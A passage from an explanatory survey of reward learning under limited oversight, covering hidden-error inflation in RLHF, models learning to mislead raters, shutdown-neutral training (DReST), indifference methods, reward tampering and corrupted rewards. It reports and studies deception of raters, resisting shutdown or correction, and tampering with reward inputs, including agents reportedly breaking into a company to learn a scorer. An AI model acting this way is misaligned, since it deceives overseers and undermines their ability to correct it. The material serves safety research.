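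If the drivers appear in the log but CUDA doesn't, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure. Let $h$ be the probability the judge assigns to a hidden failure. The judge then values the log at $1-6h$ and values an open failure at −4, its true value. The judge therefore rates a hidden failure above an open one whenever $h$ is below 5/6.

| After installing the drivers | CUDA works 50% of the time, $h=0.5$: true / looks | CUDA works 10% of the time, $h=0.9$: true / looks |
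|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 / −2 | 1 / −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 / 3.5 | −2.5 / −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 / 4.5 | −3.4 / −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should try CUDA openly but learns to hide its errors, which is deceptive inflation. In the second, CUDA will probably fail and the agent should stop. But the suspicious judge would take the lack of CUDA output for a hidden failure, so the agent tries CUDA openly anyway. This is overjustification, and it reduces the true return by 3.5 points.

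As long as CUDA has any chance of working, a hidden attempt looks better than stopping, however suspicious the judge is. If the attempt fails, it leaves the same log as stopping, and if it succeeds, it leaves a better one.

A second example reverses the logging, so that installing NumPy, a Python library, produces no output on success unless the agent asks for a long log, which the judge doesn't want to read. If the judge distrusts silence, the agent produces the long log, which is overjustification in the ordinary sense. An agent whose judge trusts silence skips the installation and still gets credit for it. This agent also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because the judge slightly underestimates the best policy and never underestimates the one that skips the installation. Since this agent hasn't justified anything, the formal definition is broader than its name suggests.

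### Correcting for what the judge can see

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF misreads the judge's choices. Suppose the algorithm knows the belief $B$. It can then look for a true return $G$ that would lead a judge with those beliefs to make the observed choices. Several returns may fit, and Lang and colleagues call the difference between them the ambiguity. It consists of every change to the return that

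1. averages to zero under each belief the judge can form, so that it never affects a choice; and
2. some reward on states could produce.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. If the judge considers both cases equally likely, the judge's choices depend only on the average of their rewards. A reward of 10 for each case would fit those choices, but so would −90 for success when errors would have been shown and 110 for success when they would have been hidden. An agent trained on the second pair would hide its errors, even though the algorithm had modelled the judge perfectly.

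Even when the judge confuses some trajectories, the ambiguity vanishes if zero is the only change that satisfies both conditions. In the NumPy example, the judge can't distinguish silent success from stopping after Python, but can recognise every other trajectory. Comparing an immediate stop with an immediate failed attempt at NumPy shows how much worse failing is than stopping. We can use that difference and the return for a failed attempt after Python to calculate the return for stopping after Python. The only remaining unknown is the return for silent success, which we can calculate from the judge's average over the two trajectories they confuse. This works because the rewards belong to states that occur in several trajectories.

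Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated judge whose choice probabilities the algorithm knew exactly. Standard RLHF failed in all four settings, and the corrected version found the best policy in three. It failed in the first CUDA setting in the table, where ambiguity remained. Ambiguity also remained in the second, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. These tests confirm the calculations in tiny environments where the agent has only one real decision.

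A small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return when the ambiguity vanishes. If ambiguity remains, some returns that fit the judge's choices have optimal policies that are even worse than the policy that looks best to the judge. Lang and colleagues suggest two ways to rely less on a model of the judge. The developer could pay for full observations of some trajectories and combine them with cheaper partial ones, or the judge could question the agent about whatever is missing from the log. Questioning the agent requires a way to get truthful answers, which nobody has yet.

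### Modelling a person's beliefs

The correction requires the probability that the judge assigns to every trajectory after every observation. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real person, and people don't think in probabilities over whole trajectories. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball.

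In an early RLHF experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only between the ball and the camera. Their approval then rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the algorithm had information about what the evaluators believed, it could credit their approval to grasping instead.

In this model, each feature $\omega$ has a value $r_\omega$ to the judge. A trajectory contains the feature to a degree $\lambda_\omega(\tau)$, and after observing $o$ the judge believes it is present to a degree $\epsilon_\omega(o)$. The true return and the judge's score are then

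$$G(\tau)=\sum_\omega\lambda_\omega(\tau)\,r_\omega,\qquad G_O(o)=\sum_\omega\epsilon_\omega(o)\,r_\omega.$$

Suppose the courier's judge has begun to suspect that a clean box after a fast handover has a 0.1 probability of hiding a broken, taped parcel. The judge scores three deliveries: a fast one with a clean box, a fast one with a dented box, and a careful one with visible tape.

$$r_{\text{fast}}+0.1\,r_{\text{broken}}+0.1\,r_{\text{tape}}=7.9,\qquad r_{\text{fast}}+r_{\text{broken}}=-10,\qquad 4+r_{\text{tape}}=3.$$

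The solution is $r_{\text{fast}}=10$, $r_{\text{broken}}=-20$ and $r_{\text{tape}}=-1$. Half the parcels break in fast handovers, so fast, taped deliveries average $10-10-1=-1$, and the courier learns to be careful. The judge supplies only these values, so the training log still has to record which parcels broke and which had tape. If the judge never scored a dented box, there would be only two equations for three unknowns. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs about the available observations span all the combinations of features that can occur.

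Assuming the wrong level of suspicion can still teach the courier a bad policy. If the algorithm assumes 0.5 when the true level is 0.1, it overestimates the value of fast handovers, because a judge that suspicious would give a fast handover 7.9 only if speed were extremely valuable. Solving the equations again gives $r_{\text{fast}}=26.8$ and $r_{\text{broken}}=-36.8$. Fast deliveries then seem to average 8.4 without tape and 7.4 with it, so the courier hands every parcel over fast without taping it, for a true average of 0. This happens for any assumed suspicion above about 0.35. Assuming no suspicion is harmless here, because fast deliveries then seem to average about −1 even without tape.

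Lang and Forré accept the objection that nobody can build an exact model, since nobody can even list the features a person uses. They propose a weaker requirement called covering, under which the assumed model must be able to represent every combination of true return and feedback that the person's real beliefs allow. A model that meets this requirement can replace the exact one if its own ambiguity vanishes. Covering holds when a linear translation from the model's features to the person's features agrees with the person's beliefs about each observation. They suggest that the internal representations of large pretrained models could supply such features, since earlier work has used linear methods to find human concepts in them. The paper is theoretical, and it is not yet known whether any existing model covers a real person's beliefs.

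### Did language models learn to mislead their raters?

The best-known evidence that RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more accurate is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, small and old by current standards, on two tasks. In the first, the model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer, and the reward came from a reward model. In the second, it wrote a program, and the reward came from the two simplest tests of that program.

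They then asked 35 people to judge answers within three minutes each, and ten students to judge programs within ten minutes each. The raters earned more for correct verdicts. They approved of the models' outputs more often after RLHF, although the outputs were hardly more often correct:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted |
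|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

After training, the models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

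Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that, during training, the reward model for the question-answering task was not given the story and the policy was given only the beginning. They estimated that 86% to 88% of these excerpts did not contain enough information to determine the answer. A policy without that information cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can improve its reward only by making its answers sound correct.

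They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and written reasoning before the answer, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the missing text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They define reward hacking as training reward rising while accuracy falls, and report none in that run either. This definition excludes the pattern Wen and colleagues originally described, in which the reward rises and accuracy stays flat.

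In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues argue that many developers cut long inputs, and that the reward model was not given the story because real raters have no time to check long articles. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentioned this choice and presented its setup as ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment, in which about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

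The critique greatly weakens the original result as evidence about ordinary RLHF. It also fits the theory well, because a reward model without the story can score an argument only on how it looks, and accuracy improved once the model was given more information. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human approval rewards a model for misleading people, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users, who may see even less of the outcome than paid raters do.

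### Rating after the consequences

A judge who cannot see an outcome may still be able to judge it once somebody shows it to them. Waiting for the real consequences can take weeks, so *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates them. An AI consultant gives advice, and the evaluator sees a simulated account of what followed before rating the advice. In three kinds of consulting task and in experiments with people, training on these ratings produced significantly more useful advice than standard RLHF on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied.

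This is an outcome-aware correction that changes the objective from how good the advice sounds to how well it turns out in the simulation, so its success depends on the simulation. Suppose the courier's judge watches a simulated customer open each box. If the simulation misses breakages, the effect is the same as when customers fail to report them, and careful handovers look better only if the simulation shows more than 60% of the breakages.

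The simulation doesn't need to identify which parcels broke. If it shows a broken parcel at random in half of the fast deliveries, fast and taped deliveries look worth 0 on average, and the courier learns to be careful. But the simulated breakage rate has to be roughly right. If the simulation shows breakage in only 20% of fast deliveries, they look worth 6 on average. Errors that the courier can cause are worse, because training searches for them. A simulator that relied on the courier's own delivery reports would give the courier a reason to write more favorable reports.

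*RLHS* acknowledges that one simple simulation may miss the causal links in long, complicated processes, and proposes simulations that adapt to the user and the situation. When a program can check the real result, as in many mathematics and coding tasks, a developer can avoid the problem by rewarding that result directly.

### When judges reward the means

A judge who can't see the outcome may instead reward whatever usually leads to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund et al., 2025) shows that mixing even a little reward for the means into the reward for the outcome can cause severe misalignment. A policy that is best for the mixed reward can do very badly on the true one.

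A per-step bonus of about 1% of the real reward can stop the courier from ever delivering a parcel. A careful handover earns 4 points and ends the delivery. Suppose the judge also adds 0.05 points for each step the courier spends at the customer's door, since deliveries happen there. With $\gamma=0.99$, handing over at once earns 4.05 points, while standing at the door forever earns $0.05/(1-0.99)=5$.

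Judges can introduce such a bonus without meaning to. If they compare short clips, they may prefer one that ends at the door over one that ends in the street, because the first delivery is closer to completion. An algorithm that assumes each clip's appeal comes from rewards earned within it will then assign a reward to being at the door.

The mixture is harmless if the judge scores changes in the courier's prospects and takes the credit back when those prospects are lost or used up. This is potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged. With a potential of 4 at the door and 0 once the delivery ends, each step of waiting earns $0.99\times4-4=-0.04$, and a handover earns $4-4=0$. Waiting forever earns a discounted total of −4, so handing over is better by 4 points, as it is under the true reward.

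A plain bonus can also be harmless in some tasks. If every delivery involves exactly one step at the door and there is no discounting, the bonus adds the same amount to every return. If the courier can wait but the bonus is below about 0.04, handing over at once is still the best choice. That limit shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so a bonus that is safe at a low $\gamma$ can stop an agent with a higher $\gamma$ from delivering anything.

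## Corrections that remove the incentive to influence an outcome

The courier that tapes its boxes raises its score by changing what the judge sees. An agent can have a similar incentive even when every judgment is correct. If its reward depends on an event, it can gain by making that event more likely. This is fine if the event is the goal, such as a parcel arriving intact, but not if the designer meant the event to provide information or give an instruction.

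*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot at a concert venue. It first works at the entrance, where it should give wristbands only to adults. Half the visitors are adults, and two thirds of all visitors look their age. The robot can ask for ID, but it loses 1 point for doing so. If it doesn't ask, there is a 1% chance that a human checks the visitor afterwards, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 point for it. Later the robot works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving someone without one.

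| Policy at the entrance | Wristband points per visitor | Drink points per visitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wristbands for people who look adult | −0.003 | 0.5 | 0.497 |
| Wristbands for everyone | −0.005 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

The first policy is best with the wristband points alone, but adding the drink points makes the second policy best, because every extra wristband means an extra sale.

### Replacing the event with one the agent cannot shift

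Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if, after any history, its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows from there. A visitor's age is unriggable, but whether the visitor has a wristband is not. Let $I_X$ be 1 if event $X$ happens and 0 otherwise. If $X$ is unriggable, a designer can safely use the reward

$$R=I_X R_1+(1-I_X)R_0,$$

because the agent can't shift the odds towards whichever of $R_1$ and $R_0$ pays more.

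If $X$ is riggable, the designer can replace it with $Y$, the hypothetical event that $X$ would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. For the concert robot, the default could be to ask everyone for ID. Then $Y$ means that the visitor is an adult, and the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. It never has to actually ask for ID, which would lose it a point per visitor. But people can no longer control the robot through the real wristband. If a manager took the wristband from a drunk adult, the robot would still earn a point for serving them.

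A second method keeps the real wristband in control. The robot gets the drink points only for visitors whose ID a human has checked, with +1 for serving an adult and −1 for serving a minor. The robot can't influence whom the human checks. Unless the human corrects a mistake, it also can't tell whether a check took place, so it has to act as if every visitor might count. An undeserved wristband no longer earns the robot anything, because the human takes it away from any minor whose drink would count. This differs from the monitored rewards described earlier, which count even when nobody sees them.

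Riggable events cause more trouble when they determine which reward the agent learns to pursue. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that an agent may accept a guaranteed loss of reward under every possible reward function to push its learning in one direction. For example, suppose the depot is equally likely to assign the courier a task worth 10 points or one worth 4, for an average of 7. If the courier can give up 2 points to make sure it gets the first task, its expected reward rises to 8. Yet doing so leaves it 2 points worse off at whichever task was the right one.

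Being unriggable is not enough either. If the courier could swap the two answers on the depot's form, each task would still have a probability of one half, but the courier would always get the wrong task. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* defines a stronger property, uninfluenceable, which the event $Y$ above has. To get this property, the designer has to work out a great deal in advance. If the agent should learn by "asking a parent", for instance, somebody has to define both "asking" and "parent".

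### Acting as if an event could not happen

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second goal is effective disbelief, which means that the agent behaves as if an unriggable event $Z$ were impossible. The designer pays a constant $c$ whenever $Z$ happens and the usual reward $R$ otherwise. The expected reward is

$$c\,\Pr(Z)+\Pr(\text{not }Z)\;\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{not }Z].$$

The policy can't change either probability, so the agent can only improve the last factor, its average reward in cases where $Z$ does not happen. Its beliefs stay accurate, but nothing it does in cases where $Z$ happens affects its reward.

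For the concert robot, let $Z$ be "no human checks this visitor" and $c$ be 0. The robot then acts as if a check were certain. Suppose a visitor looks too young. If the robot gives out a wristband, it has a 2/3 chance of losing 1 point because the visitor is a minor and a 1/3 chance of gaining 1 point by serving an adult, for an average of −1/3. If it withholds the wristband, it scores 0 for a minor. It also scores 0 for an adult, because it loses 1 point for the mistake and gains 1 at the bar. The robot therefore withholds the wristband, even though humans check only 1% of visitors.

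If the robot could influence the checks, the method would fail. With a large $c$, it would have a reason to prevent them.

### Paying the difference at a switch

Their third goal is a seamless transition from one reward to another. Suppose a courier that remembers labels averages 7 points per parcel under its current scoring, $R$. The depot may radio an order to hand over everything carefully, which brings in a new scoring, $R'$, under which the courier would average 4. A courier that foresees this has a reason to switch off its radio if doing so loses it less than 3 points. If it would average 9 under $R'$ instead, it would have a reason to provoke the order.

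To remove both motives, the agent receives a one-time corrective reward just after the switch:

$$C=V^*_R(h)-V_{R'}(h).$$

Here $V^*_R(h)$ is the most the agent could have expected from then on under the old reward, given its history $h$, and $V_{R'}(h)$ is what it expects under the new one. The switch from a task worth 7 to one worth 4 adds 3 to the agent's reward, while a switch to a task worth 9 would subtract 2.

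The proof takes one line. Before the switch, the agent expects its later rewards to add up to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_{R'}(h)+C\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V_{R'}(h)+V^*_R(h)-V_{R'}(h)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(h)\big],$$

so its best policy is the one that would be best if $R$ continued forever. After the switch it has already received $C$, so its best policy is the one for $R'$. If the concert robot switches from wristband points to drink points on its way to the bar, the correction cancels whatever it expects to earn from drinks. It then has no reason to give out extra wristbands, but still serves everyone who wears one.

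Unlike potential-based shaping, the correction is meant to change how policies rank, though both can add the same reward at the switch. With a potential of −7 before the order and −4 after it, shaping without discounting also adds $-4-(-7)=3$ at the switch. But since the final potential must be zero, shaping then adds another 4 at the end if the order came, and 7 if it didn't. The total is 7 either way, so the courier is still 3 points better off without the order. The correction changes the ranking because it adds only the 3 at the switch, with nothing later to balance it.

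The same correction can be added to a learning algorithm. Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, updates its estimates using the next action taken. Suppose a dispatcher sometimes takes over at the door and delivers a sturdy parcel carefully, for 4 points, where the courier would have earned 10. Sarsa then lowers its estimate for the step that led there, and the courier may learn to avoid the dispatcher. Adding $\alpha\gamma(10-4)$ to the update, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, cancels the effect. Q-learning needs no correction because it always uses the estimate for the best next action, regardless of who acts.

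Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, cite a 2017 experiment that fits this difference. In a grid world with interruptions, an agent trained with an algorithm derived from Q-learning allowed humans to shut it down, while an agent trained with A2C, an actor-critic method, learned to resist.

### Objections to indifference

Thornley and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Soares and others, object that an indifferent agent acts as if shutdown were impossible and has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. The courier expects 7 points whether or not the order gets through, so it would not give up 0.01 points to replace the radio's battery. It would even throw the radio away to avoid losing 0.01 points for carrying it.

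The depot could maintain the radio itself, or deduct points under the old scoring for a dead battery. Either measure works for failures the depot thinks of in advance, and Armstrong and O'Rourke don't claim more for their methods. They hope that later research will achieve corrigibility, where an agent actively helps humans to correct it. They also see it as an advantage that their methods require so little, since a designer can apply them to a reward too complicated for anyone to understand.

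The value estimates may also be wrong. Suppose the depot values the new task at 4 and adds a correction of 3, but the courier expects to earn 5 from the task. The courier then expects 8 with the order and 7 without, so it would give up almost a point to bring the order about. Armstrong and O'Rourke compute the correction from the agent's own model, whether or not that model is right. The correction is then 2, and the courier expects 7 either way. But the courier stays indifferent only as long as it keeps its mistaken estimate. If the new task is really worth 4, the courier receives 6 after every order, and an algorithm that learns from actual totals will come to estimate one point less with an order than without.

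The agent also loses nothing by deleting the correction, because before the switch, every plan for the time after it has the same corrected value. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting only $(1-\epsilon)V_{R'}$ for some small $\epsilon$, which leaves the agent a small stake in the new task. The stake has to be tiny. Giving a wristband to someone who looks young loses the concert robot an extra 1/300 of a point on average and brings in 0.99 more drink points, so the robot goes back to giving everyone a wristband once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.3%. The courier would gain a slight reason to keep its radio working and an equally slight reason to provoke the order.

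*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) builds indifference into the agent's planning model instead of the agent's reward. A designer can always make an agent indifferent to something this way, in the extreme case by deleting every reward from the model, but keeping the agent useful is difficult.

### Rewarding an agent for varying the outcome

Thornley and colleagues address shutdown by training the agent to choose between two outcomes at random, rather than by trying to make the outcomes equally valuable. They use a reward function called DReST (discounted reward for same-length trajectories).

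In their main example, an agent moves around a grid with coins and shuts down after 4 steps, or after 8 if it presses a button. It repeats this task several times, and the reward depends on how often it has already chosen the same length. Each run is a mini-episode, and the whole series is a meta-episode. In the $i$-th mini-episode, a coin of value $c$ pays

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}.$$

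Here, $N$ is the number of earlier mini-episodes with the same length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. $m$ is the largest total value of coins the agent could collect in a run of that length. In the example, the agent can collect at most a coin worth 2 in a short run and one worth 3 in a long run. Dividing by $m$ means that either coin gives a reward of 1 before discounting.

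If an agent plays two mini-episodes with $\lambda=0.81$ and always gets the best coin, it receives a reward of 1 in the first. In the second, it receives $0.81^{1/2}=0.9$ if it repeats the first mini-episode's length and $0.81^{-1/2}\approx1.11$ if it changes the length.

| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always short, or always long | 1.90 |
| Choose the length by coin toss | 2.01 |
| Alternate | 2.11 |

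The agent can't alternate, because the mini-episodes look identical and it remembers nothing from one to the next, so the best it can do is choose at random with equal probability. Most remedies for non-Markovian rewards give the agent information about the past, but DReST works only because the designer withholds that information.

Thornley and colleagues measure neutrality by the entropy of the run lengths, which is 1 when two lengths are equally likely and 0 when the agent always picks the same one. They measure usefulness as the average share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. They prove that if a meta-episode has at least two mini-episodes, any policy that maximises the DReST reward also maximises both measures.

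The DReST agent's random choice between short and long runs differs from indifference. A courier that is indifferent because it expects 7 points either way will choose whichever option offers an extra 0.01. The DReST agent still chooses at random if somebody adds a bigger coin to the long run, because $m$ rises with the coin's value.

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent trained to choose at random when it shuts down would not resist shutdown, although such an agent may sound dangerous. Outside training, they say, an agent rarely chooses directly how long it will run, and instead chooses between actions that make various lengths more or less likely. They argue that, under further conditions that advanced agents would probably meet, the agent would never give anything up to shift those probabilities. The argument depends on those conditions, and on the training carrying over to this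 kind of choice, which the agent never faced in training.

In nine small grid worlds, agents that stored their policies in tables learned to be both useful and neutral, and they needed only slightly more training than ordinary agents. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks on grid worlds and language models on written choices between shutdown times. An October 2026 update to *Towards shutdownable agents* replaced the first language-model results, which partly reflected the order of the answer options. On unseen tasks, the scores were:

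| Model | Training reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent, PPO | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Grid agent, PPO | DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Grid agent, A2C | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Grid agent, A2C | DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Four language models | Ordinary | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.999 to 1.000 |
| Four language models | DReST | 0.65 to 0.88 | 0.990 to 0.998 |

The ordinary grid agents did better on the grids they had trained on, so DReST seems to have reduced overfitting.

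A further test measured whether the language models would give up some of their score to influence when they were shut down. In one question, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work that scores 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with work that scores 9. It can raise the chance of the late shutdown to 75%, but then its work scores 2 points less in either case. The average score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, yet a neutral model should decline, because its work would score less whether the shutdown came early or late. Compared with ordinary training, DReST lowered the share of answers in which models chose to make such a sacrifice by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points when there was little to gain. DReST's effect on this behaviour, which is the one that matters for shutdown, was smaller and less even than its effect on neutrality. The test also covered only hypothetical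 shutdowns.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that usefulness is measured relative to the length of the run. In the example grid, an agent that always takes the long run collects 3 points and one that chooses by coin toss averages 2.5, but both get the maximum usefulness score of 1. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because one based on total points would reward a preference for running longer.

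### Tampering with the reward function or its input

So far, the agent has influenced events that the reward function measures correctly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that change the reward function itself or its inputs. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how their evaluation's scorer worked.

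An agent has less reason to rewrite its reward function if it judges all its plans by the current one. In one grid world, the function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent passes a user, who corrects it to reward diamonds. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though it will always act on its current function has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds. Like the indifferent courier, this second agent doesn't protect its reward function from accidents.

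Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't help if the function's input is false. In another grid world, the reward is the number of diamonds visible in a goal area. The agent can stick small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and it gets the most reward by covering its whole view with them and walking to the goal. Covering the lens also blinds the agent, which somewhat weakens the incentive to tamper when the agent needs the camera to find its way. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover that one and still see, so the incentive is stronger.

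As with Turner's problem, grading whole histories can help, for example by rewarding the agent only while it follows a deterministic policy that reliably does the task. But anyone who knew that policy could program it directly. Designers need a reward for success, however the agent achieves it.

### Rewards on beliefs

Everitt and colleagues analyse a proposal by Hibbard to reward what the agent believes about the world instead of what its sensors show. A commenter suggested this approach in reply to Turner.

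Suppose a program replaces the judge and scores the unlabelled courier's own camera image after each handover. Unlike the judge, the program deducts the point for tape. A fast handover with tape then always scores 9, compared with 4 for a careful one, so the courier tapes every box.

Suppose the program instead reads the courier's probability that the parcel is intact. The courier knows it applied tape, so a clean image leaves its belief at 50%. A fast handover with tape then scores −1, as it would with a judge who knew about the tape, so the courier chooses careful handovers. If the courier's beliefs are accurate, this score is the effective reward, and the correction restores the original objective.

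The program has to average over the possibilities, as it does here. If it gave +10 whenever the courier thought the parcel was at least as likely to be intact as broken, the courier could hand it over quickly without looking at the box and always get 10 points. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function can avoid this by giving a reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task. The agent then has a reason to gather evidence.

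The method also makes several assumptions about the agent's beliefs:

- The reward function can read them. One network might store 90% confidence that a parcel is intact as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version of the same network as (0.1, 0.9). A program written for the first would then reward broken parcels. This is a concrete form of the sceptical reply to the same proposal, that somebody has to find the right thing in the agent's model.
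- They contain the outcome. A model trained to predict observations has reason to keep track of real diamonds only if later observations can reveal them. In the grid world they can, because the agent can clear its lens again.
- The agent has no reason to corrupt them. Everitt and colleagues show that it has no incentive to influence its future predictive models if it plans as though it will keep the current one, the reward function stays fixed, and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

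These results concern incentives in a formal model, and Everitt and colleagues leave experimental tests to later work. A reward that nobody can tamper with may still describe the wrong task.

### Learning from a corrupt reward

A reward signal can also be wrong without any tampering. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies environments where a sensory error or a software bug can make an agent observe a reward that differs from the true one. Standard methods do badly in these environments, even under strong simplifying assumptions and when they try to compensate for possible errors. An agent that looks for high rewards will also find the places where an error produces them.

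Suppose the damage sensor at one address always reports that the parcel is intact. If the courier learns about this address only through that sensor, its observations are the same as if parcels never broke there. It should hand parcels over quickly if they never break and carefully if they do, but it cannot learn which is true, however many deliveries it makes.

Information from other sources can expose a sensor's errors. If customers also phone the depot about damage, a complaint about a parcel that the sensor recorded as intact shows that one of the two is wrong. If there are three sources and at most one is faulty, the majority is right. This works only if the sources don't share the same fault and the courier can't influence them all. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues find that richer data can sometimes deal completely with systematic sensory errors. Their examples include inverse reinforcement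 learning, where an agent infers the reward from somebody's behaviour.

They also find that randomisation can limit the damage under some assumptions. Suppose that among 100 addresses, one has a faulty sensor that reports 10 points when the true average is −10. Another 19 have a true average of 7, and the rest average 0. A courier that always goes to the address with the highest reported reward averages −10. If it picks at random among the 20 addresses with the highest reported rewards, it averages 6.15. But if ten of those 20 had the same fault, it would average −1.5.
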